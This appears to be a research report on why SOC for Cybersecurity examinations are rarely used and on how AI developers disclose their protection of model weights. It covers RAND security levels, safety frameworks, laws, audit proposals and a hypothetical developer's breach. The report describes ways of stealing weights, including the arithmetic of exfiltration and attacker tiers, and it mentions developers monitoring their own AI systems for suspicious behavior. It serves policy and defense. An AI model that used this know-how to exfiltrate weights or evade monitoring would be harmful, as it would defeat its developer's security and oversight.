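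Two searches can't show that no organization has had the examination. Search engines miss documents, and a company may commission one for its board and never publish the report. But a company that had paid for a report it could show to anyone would have good reason to advertise it, so the lack of announcements is some evidence that few companies have one.

The AICPA's own material gives mixed signals about the examination. The AICPA still sells the practitioners' guide, at $119 for the e-book or $99 for members, and published a 2024 edition. However, its topic page for the examination lists only the guide for SOC for Supply Chain. The two sets of criteria the AICPA put out for comment in late 2026 are both for SOC 2, and O'Bannon attributes the October draft to the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group.

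Accounting firms still list the service. GBQ calls the examination "relatively new" and tells clients that few of their competitors will be able to produce a report. BDO has marketed it in an undated flyer, *Yes, You Need a SOC for Cyber Report*. Schellman last updated its 2019 post in November 2025 and left in the forecast for early 2020. Judging by these pages, a company could probably find a firm to do the work, but they are poor evidence of sales because leaving a service on a website takes almost no effort.

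Researchers and firms study the rest of the SOC family. CBIZ's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, a benchmark study of 2024 reports, found that auditors took an average of 69.9 days to issue a report after the period ended. Schoenfeld collected reports on service organizations by hand for *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* because the SEC does not gather them. Someone could try the same for SOC for Cybersecurity but would miss every report that management kept private.

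### Customers ask for SOC 2

Companies usually pay for a security report because someone they depend on, most often a customer, has asked for one, and customers ask for SOC 2. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* describes the pressure to get a SOC 2 report as strong enough to have brought new auditors into the market and spread software that helps companies prepare.

The habit has spread to law firms, which few people think of as technology suppliers. According to Mondaq's *SOC 2 Type II For Law Firms*, corporate clients now ask law firms to show their security controls, sometimes before signing a contract, and a type 2 SOC 2 report has become the accepted proof. The article advises law firms on keeping clients, so it may exaggerate how common this is. A SOC for Cybersecurity examination would cover the whole firm, but a client who wants to know who can open its files would learn more from the tests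 in a SOC 2 report.

The best figures come from Schoenfeld, who found that about 29% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had SOC audits of the services they provide to others (roughly 145 companies). Companies were more likely to have one the more their business involved managing data for corporate customers. Schoenfeld concluded that these audits are mainly for customers, not investors. SOC for Cybersecurity was also meant to serve investors, but they have less power to demand a report than a large customer, which can refuse to sign a contract until it sees one.

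The AICPA seems to have noticed the difference in demand. Its 2022 letter to the SEC, *Request for Comment on Proposed Rule, Cybersecurity Risk Management*, described increased demand for SOC 2 reports over several years. In a footnote about common standards for cybersecurity reporting, the AICPA wrote that accountants could provide assurance "if and when the market demands it". The footnote concerns a hoped-for global standard, so it isn't an admission that the 2017 examination had failed, but the wording is cautious for an organization that had been offering such assurance for five years.

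Competition from SOC 2 has probably grown since then. Some specialists quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* worry that tool vendors are selling SOC 2 as fast, cheap and easy, and that a few small firms may be signing large numbers of reports. Many buyers will accept these reports even if some are poor. A service company that wants a report it can publish can also add a SOC 3 report to a SOC 2 examination it has already paid for, as IBM's example suggests.

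This explanation is convincing for software companies, but it doesn't cover the shoe retailer. Its customers don't send security questionnaires, and nobody with any power over it seems to have asked for an independent public report. A bank that lends to the retailer could ask, but there's little sign that banks do.

### No law requires it

No law requires companies to have this examination, which must reduce demand, since public companies buy annual financial audits partly because they have to. But SOC 2 is also voluntary and many companies get it, so the lack of a legal requirement explains little unless private parties also have no strong reason to insist on SOC for Cybersecurity.

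Regulation could still create some demand indirectly. Smith listed large public companies first among likely customers, followed by banks and the many financial businesses under New York's cybersecurity rules, which already had to make a representation about their programs to the state's Department of Financial Services. He also expected regulators to read published reports and rely on them, sparing companies some of the cost and disruption of separate inspections. If a regulator's inspectors do the same work anyway, the company saves nothing by paying for the opinion.

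### Cost and readiness

Smith told EisnerAmper's audience that the examination would be expensive because accountants would set their fees according to its scope and risk. Public prices are hard to find. The nearest guide is Schoenfeld's estimate that companies with service-organization audits paid about $900,000 more a year in audit-related fees, an increase of about 70%. That would buy 3,000 hours of work at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. The estimate is a correlation among large companies, not a price, and a smaller company would pay much less. Examining a whole organization could cost more than examining a single system, although Schellman suggested that a company with a SOC 2 report might pay less because the two examinations overlap.

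Large companies will pay such sums when they expect something in return. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported paying $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018. Cost alone therefore can't explain why the largest companies avoid SOC for Cybersecurity. Cost combined with an uncertain benefit is a better explanation. A SOC 2 report can decide whether a company wins a particular contract, but the investor experiments give a finance director no evidence of a benefit that concrete.

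Readiness is a related obstacle. Smith thought most companies saw cybersecurity as a strategic risk but few had mature programs. Management must address all nine categories in the description, and the practitioner tests controls across the whole organization. A company that has focused on the system its customers ask about may be ready for a SOC 2 examination long before the rest of its network is ready for SOC for Cybersecurity. Narrowing the scope would help, but it would remove the main advantage over SOC 2.

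Smith also pointed out that security managers like maturity models, which grade each part of a program from one to five. A board can see from the grades that its program has improved from a two to a three, while an accountant's favorable opinion looks the same each year, however much the program improves. Consultants who use maturity models also report privately, so a company can learn that it scores a two without telling its investors.

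A shortage of qualified accounting firms may have limited the examination's use among smaller companies. In 2017 the Journal of Accountancy predicted that many accounting firms would lack the expertise to offer it, and BDO's Jeff Ward expected companies to turn first to the accountants they already used. A small company whose accountant couldn't do the work might never have heard of the examination.

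### The risks of a public opinion

A company could receive a favorable opinion in March and suffer a devastating breach in May. Smith said that this "wouldn't look good" for the company or the accounting firm, and he mentioned a possible class action, in which many investors sue together. Financial auditors face a similar risk, but public companies must have financial audits, while a company can avoid this risk by not commissioning the examination.

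Accounting firms also have reasons for caution. In 2017 Smith said that Crowe Horwath was still working out how the new engagement would affect its liability insurance and that it would look closely at clients before accepting them. The opinion also covers vendors' work, which the firm may find hard to test. The chance to sue the auditor made assurance more attractive to some of Navarro and Sutton's investors, but an accounting firm would see the risk of being sued as a cost and either charge for it or turn the client away.

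These worries are plausible, but the evidence for them is practitioners' expectations. Smith didn't cite a lawsuit or a company that had declined the examination for fear of one. Management can also limit the embarrassment by keeping an unfavorable report private, though it will still have paid for a report meant for the public.

Fear of informing attackers is a weaker explanation. The report leaves out the tests, partly for that reason, and the rest is a general description of the kind companies already publish in SOC 3 reports and annual reports. A security chief might still object to publishing anything, but that objection also applies to the cheaper alternatives.

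### The SEC's rule as a substitute

Companies have always been able to describe their own security without having an accountant examine it. Smith said this was probably the cheapest approach, as long as the people asking continued to accept it. Since the SEC adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule in July 2023, US public companies have had to disclose a version of this description every year.

The rule required companies to report material incidents promptly and added a cybersecurity section to their annual reports. In that section, companies describe their processes for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, and how those processes fit into their wider risk management. They disclose whether they use outside assessors, consultants or auditors, and whether they have processes to oversee the risks from service providers. They also explain whether cybersecurity risks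 have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. Finally, they describe how the board oversees these risks, which managers are responsible for them, and what relevant expertise those managers have.

Much of this overlaps with the description criteria, as the AICPA told the SEC, but the answers are much shorter than a full description. Large companies typically write a page or two, often in similar language, about committees, frameworks and training. They don't have to set out specific security objectives or state that their controls work.

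No outside opinion is required, either. A company must disclose whether it uses assessors but doesn't have to name them or publish what they found. It can truthfully tell investors that independent experts review its program, even if their last review found serious problems. This gives the company some of the credibility of an examination without the risk of having to publish an unfavorable opinion. Investors still have some protection, because a company can face enforcement action or a lawsuit for materially misleading statements in its annual report.

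The rule could have helped SOC for Cybersecurity, because a company that already has to write about its program every year has less left to do to expand the text to meet the AICPA's criteria and hire an accountant to examine it. The AICPA hoped that the SEC would find its criteria useful and explained that accountants could provide assurance on the disclosures, but it did not ask the SEC to require that assurance. Without a requirement, companies meet their legal duty by writing a page or two, and the University of Vaasa's finding that markets barely reacted to the first full year of these disclosures gives them little reason to go further.

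The SEC rule can explain only part of the low uptake. Smith hadn't seen a report in 2020, three years before the SEC adopted the rule, so uptake was already low. The rule also doesn't apply to most private companies, which are free to describe their security in their own words or say nothing about it.

### California's cybersecurity audits

California has gone further than the SEC by requiring an audit. Regulations from its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, took effect in January 2026. They apply to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also apply to businesses with more than about $26.6 million in revenue that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 Californian consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. A retailer with a busy website could easily qualify.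 Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must certify to the agency by 1 April 2028 that they have completed an audit covering 2027. Smaller businesses have until 2029 or 2030.

The accounting profession saw an opportunity in the CPPA's proposal, and one public comment letter presented the AICPA's attestation standards and SOC examinations, emphasizing independence and consistent reporting. The final regulations require auditors to use procedures and standards accepted in the auditing profession, such as those of the AICPA or the International Organization for Standardization. A SOC for Cybersecurity practitioner should easily meet that requirement.

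The standard report would not be enough, however. An audit under the regulations examines how the business protects personal information, and it must address specific measures where they apply, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, access controls and penetration testing. The auditor must also describe gaps and weaknesses in detail, whereas a SOC for Cybersecurity report with a favorable opinion leaves that detail in the practitioner's files. A company may reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose if it fills in whatever is missing, so the retailer could have one firm write both a public report for investors and a private one with its findings on personal information.

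The retailer would have little reason to choose that arrangement. The regulations allow it to use its own internal auditors if they are independent of the security program, which would probably be cheaper. It could also expand a SOC 2 examination or an ISO 27001 audit. The business sends the agency a certification that the audit took place, but keeps the audit report to itself unless the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it. California is therefore likely to create a lot of work for security auditors from 2027, but very little of it has to produce a public report.

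## What do AI developers now publish about protecting model weights?

An AI developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are in much the same position as the shoe retailer's unreleased designs. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, but anyone who can read the weight files can copy them. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and a thief with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

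Weight theft is a concern even for people who have no dealings with the developer, because a stolen model that helps its users design weapons is dangerous even if the developer monitors every paying customer. Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research organization, told VentureBeat for its article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he worried less about existing models than about the next ones, which he thought could plausibly matter to national security within two years.

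### What protection involves

To protect its weights, a developer first has to know where every copy is, because security at a data center doesn't protect a copy on a laptop. Copies can exist on the servers that handle customer requests, on training computers, in backups and at cloud providers. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though he expected developers to confine them to data centers over time.

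The developer also has to limit who can read the files. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described the controls it was planning in October 2024. No employee would have standing access to the weights. Someone who needed them would give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would then expire. Researchers would work through tools that never gave them the files directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them.

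Some intruders will get past these controls, so a developer can also limit how much data leaves its servers. A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. With a limit of ten megabits per second, the copy would take about 18 days, which gives the security staff time to notice. The limit is practical because a chatbot's written answers are much smaller than its weights. It has to apply to all the servers together, because a thief who could send pieces from 100 servers at once, each with its own ten-megabit limit, would finish in under five hours. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

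How well each of these controls works depends on the attacker. Two-person approval stops a careless employee and probably a dishonest one, but an intelligence service might recruit both people or tamper with the hardware before the developer buys it. A claim that weights are "secure" therefore means little unless the developer says which kinds of attackers they are secure against.

### RAND's five security levels

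The common measure of weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can probably defeat the corresponding kind of attacker.

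| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
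| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe results, and Irregular calls the report's lists of security measures for reaching them "preliminary." Nobody appears to certify that a company has reached a given level, so a developer that claims SL3 is giving its own assessment.

Developers and researchers have nevertheless adopted the vocabulary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for data centers. RAND has since extended the framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer whose weights are secure could still lose much of its lead if an employee described a training method to a competitor.

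### SOC reports and ISO certificates

OpenAI gives the most detailed public account of what its certificates cover. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight products for businesses and schools. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API that other companies use to access its models, have a type 2 SOC 2 report and certificates under ISO 27001 for security and ISO 27701 for privacy. The other two products have two of these three credentials. Two products for government customers have separate US government authorizations.

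According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers the period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and addresses security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. Customers with an account can read the report, while anyone can view the ISO 27001 certificate.

The list is organized by product and does not include the consumer version of ChatGPT or the computers on which OpenAI trains new models. The SOC 2 report probably defines its scope more precisely, but only its permitted readers can check. The widest scope in OpenAI's *Security & privacy* is for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. OpenAI's management system under that standard covers its consumer and business products and its models, but weight security is at most a small part of the standard.

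It is less clear whether OpenAI has a SOC 3 report, the short version that anyone may read. StackPosture, an independent tracker of companies' certificates, lists a public one as last checked in June 2026. OpenAI's compliance pages mention only SOC 2, so the entry is worth checking against the report itself.

Anthropic lists type 1 and type 2 SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Customers can request copies through its trust portal. The ISO 42001 certificate came from Schellman Compliance, a certification body related to the audit firm that advises clients about SOC for Cybersecurity. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a state government record from April, places Claude for Enterprise inside the production hosting that the SOC 2 auditor assessed. This suggests that the report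 covers the servers where customers use the model, but it doesn't establish whether the report also covers the research systems where Anthropic builds new models.

Google's reports belong mainly to Google Cloud, which rents out computing and sells Google's models to businesses. It has SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates and publishes a SOC 3 report. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has advertised a type 2 SOC 2 report to business customers. Meta does not seem to advertise a SOC report on the systems that hold its AI models. For years it gave away the weights of its main models, which left little to protect, but it has recently kept some models closed.

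None of the five appears to have issued a SOC for Cybersecurity report. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists one among its certificates, and the December 2026 searches found none from any company, though an AI developer could have an unpublished one.

### What the companies promise about weights

AI developers make their promises about weights in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous models. These frameworks mostly rely on thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original idea was an if-then commitment, in which a model that reached a dangerous capability would trigger stricter protection against misuse and theft.

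Anthropic called its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, but its ASL-3 is not the same as SL3 on RAND's scale. According to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, the ASL-3 standards aim to prevent misuse and protect weights from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insider threats.

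The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on which attackers are plausible. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It makes the same SL4 recommendation for models that can automate AI research, and adds that even the chief executive should be unable to misuse them. Its own plans for those models include ambitious security research and central logs of all important development work, which it would search for suspicious behavior by employees and by its AI systems.

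Anthropic explains the gap by saying it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It also cites RAND's judgment that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies, according to an unofficial copy of its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Both arguments have some force, but the result is still that the document's strongest security target is a recommendation to the industry, and the firm promise is weaker and harder to measure.

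Readers can follow some of the progress. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the first, from February 2026, has a section on notable security controls. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company selected and began two of the ambitious research projects in April. The public roadmap is redacted, partly to avoid revealing current protections to attackers, but employees and the board see the full version.

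Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewer would receive a nearly complete copy and publish a critique, and could not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy asks for expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities but doesn't mention network security. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its report on time without testing whether anyone could steal the weights.

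OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, submitted to the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organization), describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. The underlying policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, lists security controls for such models, including independent audits.

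Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties its thresholds to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends protection at about SL2 for a model that gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents these as levels the whole field should adopt.

xAI named an attacker without using the scale. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, it claimed security good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, which leaves out foreign intelligence services. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 reserved its strictest security for models that reached a critical risk threshold, and promised it only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

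These policies change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so anyone comparing developers should check the date on each document.

### What the law requires

California was the first American state to require AI developers to publish how they protect model weights. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

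The law requires a developer to follow its framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But it does not set a minimum level of security, so a company that aims to stop only amateurs could comply by describing that aim accurately. A developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets or its own defenses.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. That would be an improvement, because outsiders could learn of a theft before it caused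 harm.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so the first are at least a year away. Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026) reports that the founder of an AI assurance company, speaking at a product launch, described two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, as mandating independent AI auditors and a state registry. He sells the service such laws would create demand for, so his summary needs to be checked against the laws themselves.

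The European Union is more specific about weights. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. The chapter also lists measures for unreleased weights, such as a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption, and limits on who can read them. Signatories should arrange independent security reviews where appropriate.

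OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Much of the information produced under the code goes to the EU's AI Office. Signatories publish only summaries, and only when necessary to deal with serious risks, so European regulators may learn far more about a developer's weight security than investors or the public do.

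### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord asks all the main American developers for an external auditor at the same time, including Meta, which had stayed out of the European code.

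The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. AURÄI's founder compared it and the new state laws to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and called this AI's "SOX moment". The comparison overstates the accord's force, since Sarbanes-Oxley legally required executives to certify their companies' controls.

The auditor will also need criteria to audit against, and the companies could choose anything from the Trust Services Criteria to a new AI standard. Someone who examined only how the board oversees safety, and not how the weights are protected, could still count as an "auditor."

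### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for such audits, came out eight months before the accord. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Its several dozen contributors come from research institutes, universities and companies that test AI models. Most did not necessarily endorse every claim, and some work for organizations that would benefit from a market in AI audits.

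An auditor would cover four kinds of risk: information security, including model theft; deliberate misuse; unintended behavior by the AI; and social harms such as addiction. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could define their own criteria, whereas in SOC for Cybersecurity management sets the objectives.

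Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that measure how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas RAND's levels measure how strong a developer's security is. At AAL-1, the best of current practice in AI, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

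A developer could therefore have weak security confirmed by a very reliable audit, or strong security that no outsider has properly verified. To be useful, a public statement about weights would need to give both the security level and the assurance level, for example "SL3, verified at AAL-2".

The proposal also requires auditors to consider the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and wrongly applies the result to the whole. For example, an audit of the service that customers use might miss an unreleased model on a research cluster, which a thief would probably prefer to steal. Individual audits could still focus on one subject, as long as together they covered the developer's software, hardware and operating practices.

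The paper also questions annual reports for fast-moving systems, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes stating the conditions on which each finding depends and automatically withdrawing the finding when they no longer hold. Slow-moving subjects such as governance would get periodic reviews, software would continuously monitor fast-changing ones, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. Boards and sometimes regulators would see the full report, and the public would see a summary or a redacted version.

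All of this depends on auditors who are competent and willing to report findings their clients won't like. Brundage and colleagues want financial ties between developers and auditors disclosed, limits on developers choosing auditors for their leniency, and a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the one for auditors of American public companies. No such body exists for AI yet, and the paper presents its scheme as a deliberately ambitious long-term vision.

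### The AICPA's certification for AI agents

The AICPA entered this market in October 2026 through a certification partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions). The partners claim that the certification provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide to AI tools for professionals.

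AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorized to audit against it, wrote that as of February, AIUC attacked the agent with thousands of test scenarios drawn from real incidents, repeated the tests every quarter and issued the certificate, while the audit firm collected and reported other evidence. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that gained full accreditation in November, says auditors look at production code, configuration and logs. Its first audit was of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service.

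AIUC-1's testing is more direct than an ordinary SOC 2 examination requires, but it covers the agent. Suppose a hotel chain buys a booking agent that runs on a large developer's model. AIUC-1 addresses risks such as a guest tricking the agent into revealing another guest's address. The developer holds the weights, and the agent's certificate would not show who can copy them. A large developer could have its own agent certified, with the SOC 2 part covering the system behind it, but AIUC-1's published headings do not include the theft of weights.

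One company, AIUC, also wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, how much weight a certificate carries depends on its structure and governance, and on whether the market accepts it. Selling insurance could make AIUC stricter about which agents it certifies, but only if it pays a good share of the accident claims itself.

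## Would it be better evidence of weight protection than SOC 2?

AI developers' certificates mostly cover the products customers pay for, but a thief would probably rather steal an unreleased model. A hypothetical company helps show whether SOC for Cybersecurity would give the public better evidence.

Pelham AI has 900 employees. It sells a chatbot and an API, both running on servers it rents from two large cloud providers. It trains new models on a separate research cluster of several thousand specialized processors in a hosting partner's building. The partner's technicians guard the doors and replace broken machines, and Pelham's engineers do everything else over the network.

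The released model's weights are on both clouds, because the servers have to load them to answer customers. The research cluster holds the unreleased successor and its checkpoints, the copies that training software saves every few hours so a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. Each night, a program copies the newest checkpoint to backup storage that the research team rents from one of the cloud providers. The API also runs on that provider's machines but doesn't use the backup storage.

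### What Pelham would disclose

Under DC2, the criterion on sensitive information, Pelham's management might write:

> Our principal types of sensitive information are our customers' conversations and files, our employees' records, our source code and training methods, and the weights of our released and unreleased models, including checkpoints.

A checkpoint from late in training can be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

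Management also needs at least one objective that covers the weights:

> We allow only authorized people and systems to access model weights, and we prevent unauthorized copying, wherever we or our suppliers store the weights.

This wording is better than a promise to protect "intellectual property" because it names the weights and includes the suppliers. It contains no numbers and doesn't mention who might try to steal the weights. A cautious legal department would probably approve it.

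An entity-wide examination for 2025 would cover both cloud accounts, the research cluster, the backup storage, the offices and the hosting partner's work. If Pelham narrowed the scope to model weights, the examination would cover every place the weights are stored.

Suppose that one night in March 2025, an intruder used a contractor's stolen password to open the backup storage and began copying a two-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabit per second. Copying the whole file would have taken about four and a half hours. An alarm went off, and Pelham's staff cut the connection after 40 minutes, by which time the intruder had 300 gigabytes, or 15% of the file.

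DC6 covers only incidents that significantly impaired the company's objectives. Pelham promised to prevent unauthorized copying of weights and somebody copied some, so management should probably disclose the incident. But if the objective had been to prevent the theft of its "models", management could have argued that 15% of a checkpoint isn't a working model and that it had met the objective. A single word in DC3 could decide whether the public hears about the intruder. Suppose Pelham does disclose it:

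> In March 2025, an unauthorized person used a contractor's stolen credentials to copy part of an unreleased model's weights from backup storage. We ended the access the same night and found no evidence of a complete copy. We now require a physical security key to open that storage.

### Four reports on the same developer

Pelham could commission a type 2 SOC 2 report on its API, a SOC 3 report on the API, an entity-wide SOC for Cybersecurity report, or one narrowed to its model weights. The table shows what a member of the public would learn from each. It assumes that Pelham is honest but volunteers little, and that the SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports carve out both cloud providers.

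| Claim | SOC 2 on the API | SOC 3 on the API | SOC for Cybersecurity, whole company | SOC for Cybersecurity, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies are | Nothing. Customers may learn where the API's copies run. | Perhaps the names of the two clouds | That Pelham holds weights and uses a research cluster and a hosting partner | The kinds of places that hold weights |
| Who can read them | Nothing. Customers see the API's access controls and the tests. | That the API's access controls met the criteria | How Pelham approves and removes access in general | How Pelham approves and removes access to weights |
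| Limits on export | Nothing. Customers learn of them only if Pelham lists such a control. | Nothing | Perhaps a sentence among the key security processes | Probably a short description without the figures |
| Attacker withstood | Nothing, and probably nothing for customers either | Nothing | Nothing, unless Pelham volunteers it | Nothing, unless Pelham volunteers it |
| Recent incidents | Nothing. Customers would not see the March copying, which happened outside the API. | Nothing | The March copying | The March copying |
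| Controls at hosts | Nothing. Customers learn which controls Pelham expects the clouds to run. | That the opinion leaves out the clouds' controls | How Pelham supervises its suppliers, with an opinion that extends to their work | How the hosts protect weights, with an opinion that extends to their work |

The public learns only that the SOC 2 report exists. Customers who are allowed to read it get the most detailed evidence in the table, but only about the released model. Readers of the SOC 2 or SOC 3 report would learn nothing about the unreleased model.

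The weights-only column looks best partly because Pelham is honest. A less honest company could limit the scope to the weights of its released models, and a hurried reader might not notice that the title left out the unreleased ones.

The worst gap is the row on attackers, which is nearly blank in every column.

### The case for SOC for Cybersecurity

The unreleased model is not served through the API, so a report on the API leaves the kind of gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about. An entity-wide SOC for Cybersecurity examination includes the research cluster by default. Pelham would have trouble adding the cluster to its SOC 2 examination, because the cluster serves nobody outside the company.

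Zeltser complains in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that a company undergoing SOC 2 draws the system's boundary and selects its auditor. Pelham could do both in a SOC for Cybersecurity examination too. But leaving the cluster out of a SOC 2 report on the API is normal and needs no explanation. To leave it out of a SOC for Cybersecurity report, Pelham would have to depart from the default and give the report a narrower title, which would at least give outsiders something to ask about.

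The hosting partner is another reason to prefer SOC for Cybersecurity. A technician who replaces a failed drive leaves with the data on it, unless Pelham has encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere. Pelham could carve the partner out of a SOC 2 report, but the AICPA doesn't allow that in SOC for Cybersecurity. Pelham's accountant would therefore want to see the building's entry records and proof that the partner destroyed old drives.

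The rule against carve-outs would produce new evidence about the hosting partner, which holds the unreleased model, but little about the large cloud providers. For the cloud providers, the practitioner would mostly rely on SOC 2 reports that Pelham's customers could probably request for themselves. The hosting partner is smaller and may depend on Pelham for much of its income, so it has more reason to agree to a visit from the practitioner.

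SOC for Cybersecurity is also better for incident disclosure. Pelham's API customers could read all of its SOC 2 report without learning that somebody had copied part of the next model. However, under SOC for Cybersecurity, Pelham's own objective determines which incidents count, and disclosure can be slow. If the accountant finished ten weeks after the end of the year, the public would learn about the March 2025 copying in March 2026. That is too late for anyone who needs to react to the theft, but still useful for judging Pelham's record.

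Pelham may also publish the whole SOC for Cybersecurity report, which contains much more than a SOC 3 report, but it may keep an unfavorable one private. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers already have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. A standard report would limit Pelham's control over the wording, but Pelham would still decide whether to publish it.

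Publication helps even if outside readers aren't security experts, because Pelham's employees can read the report too. Unlike an investor, an engineer who knows that 40 contractors share a password to the backup storage would notice if management told the public that only authorized people have access. Knowing that its own staff could catch a false statement gives management a reason to be careful about what it writes.

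### The case against

Pelham's management sets the objectives, so it could write a vague one and still receive a favorable opinion. SOC 2 has the same problem, since customers care about their own data and rarely have a reason to ask for a promise about an unreleased model. Large customers can negotiate the SOC 2 commitments that affect them, but outsiders have little influence over how demanding Pelham makes an objective about its research cluster. SOC for Cybersecurity does at least let Pelham make a public promise about the weights.

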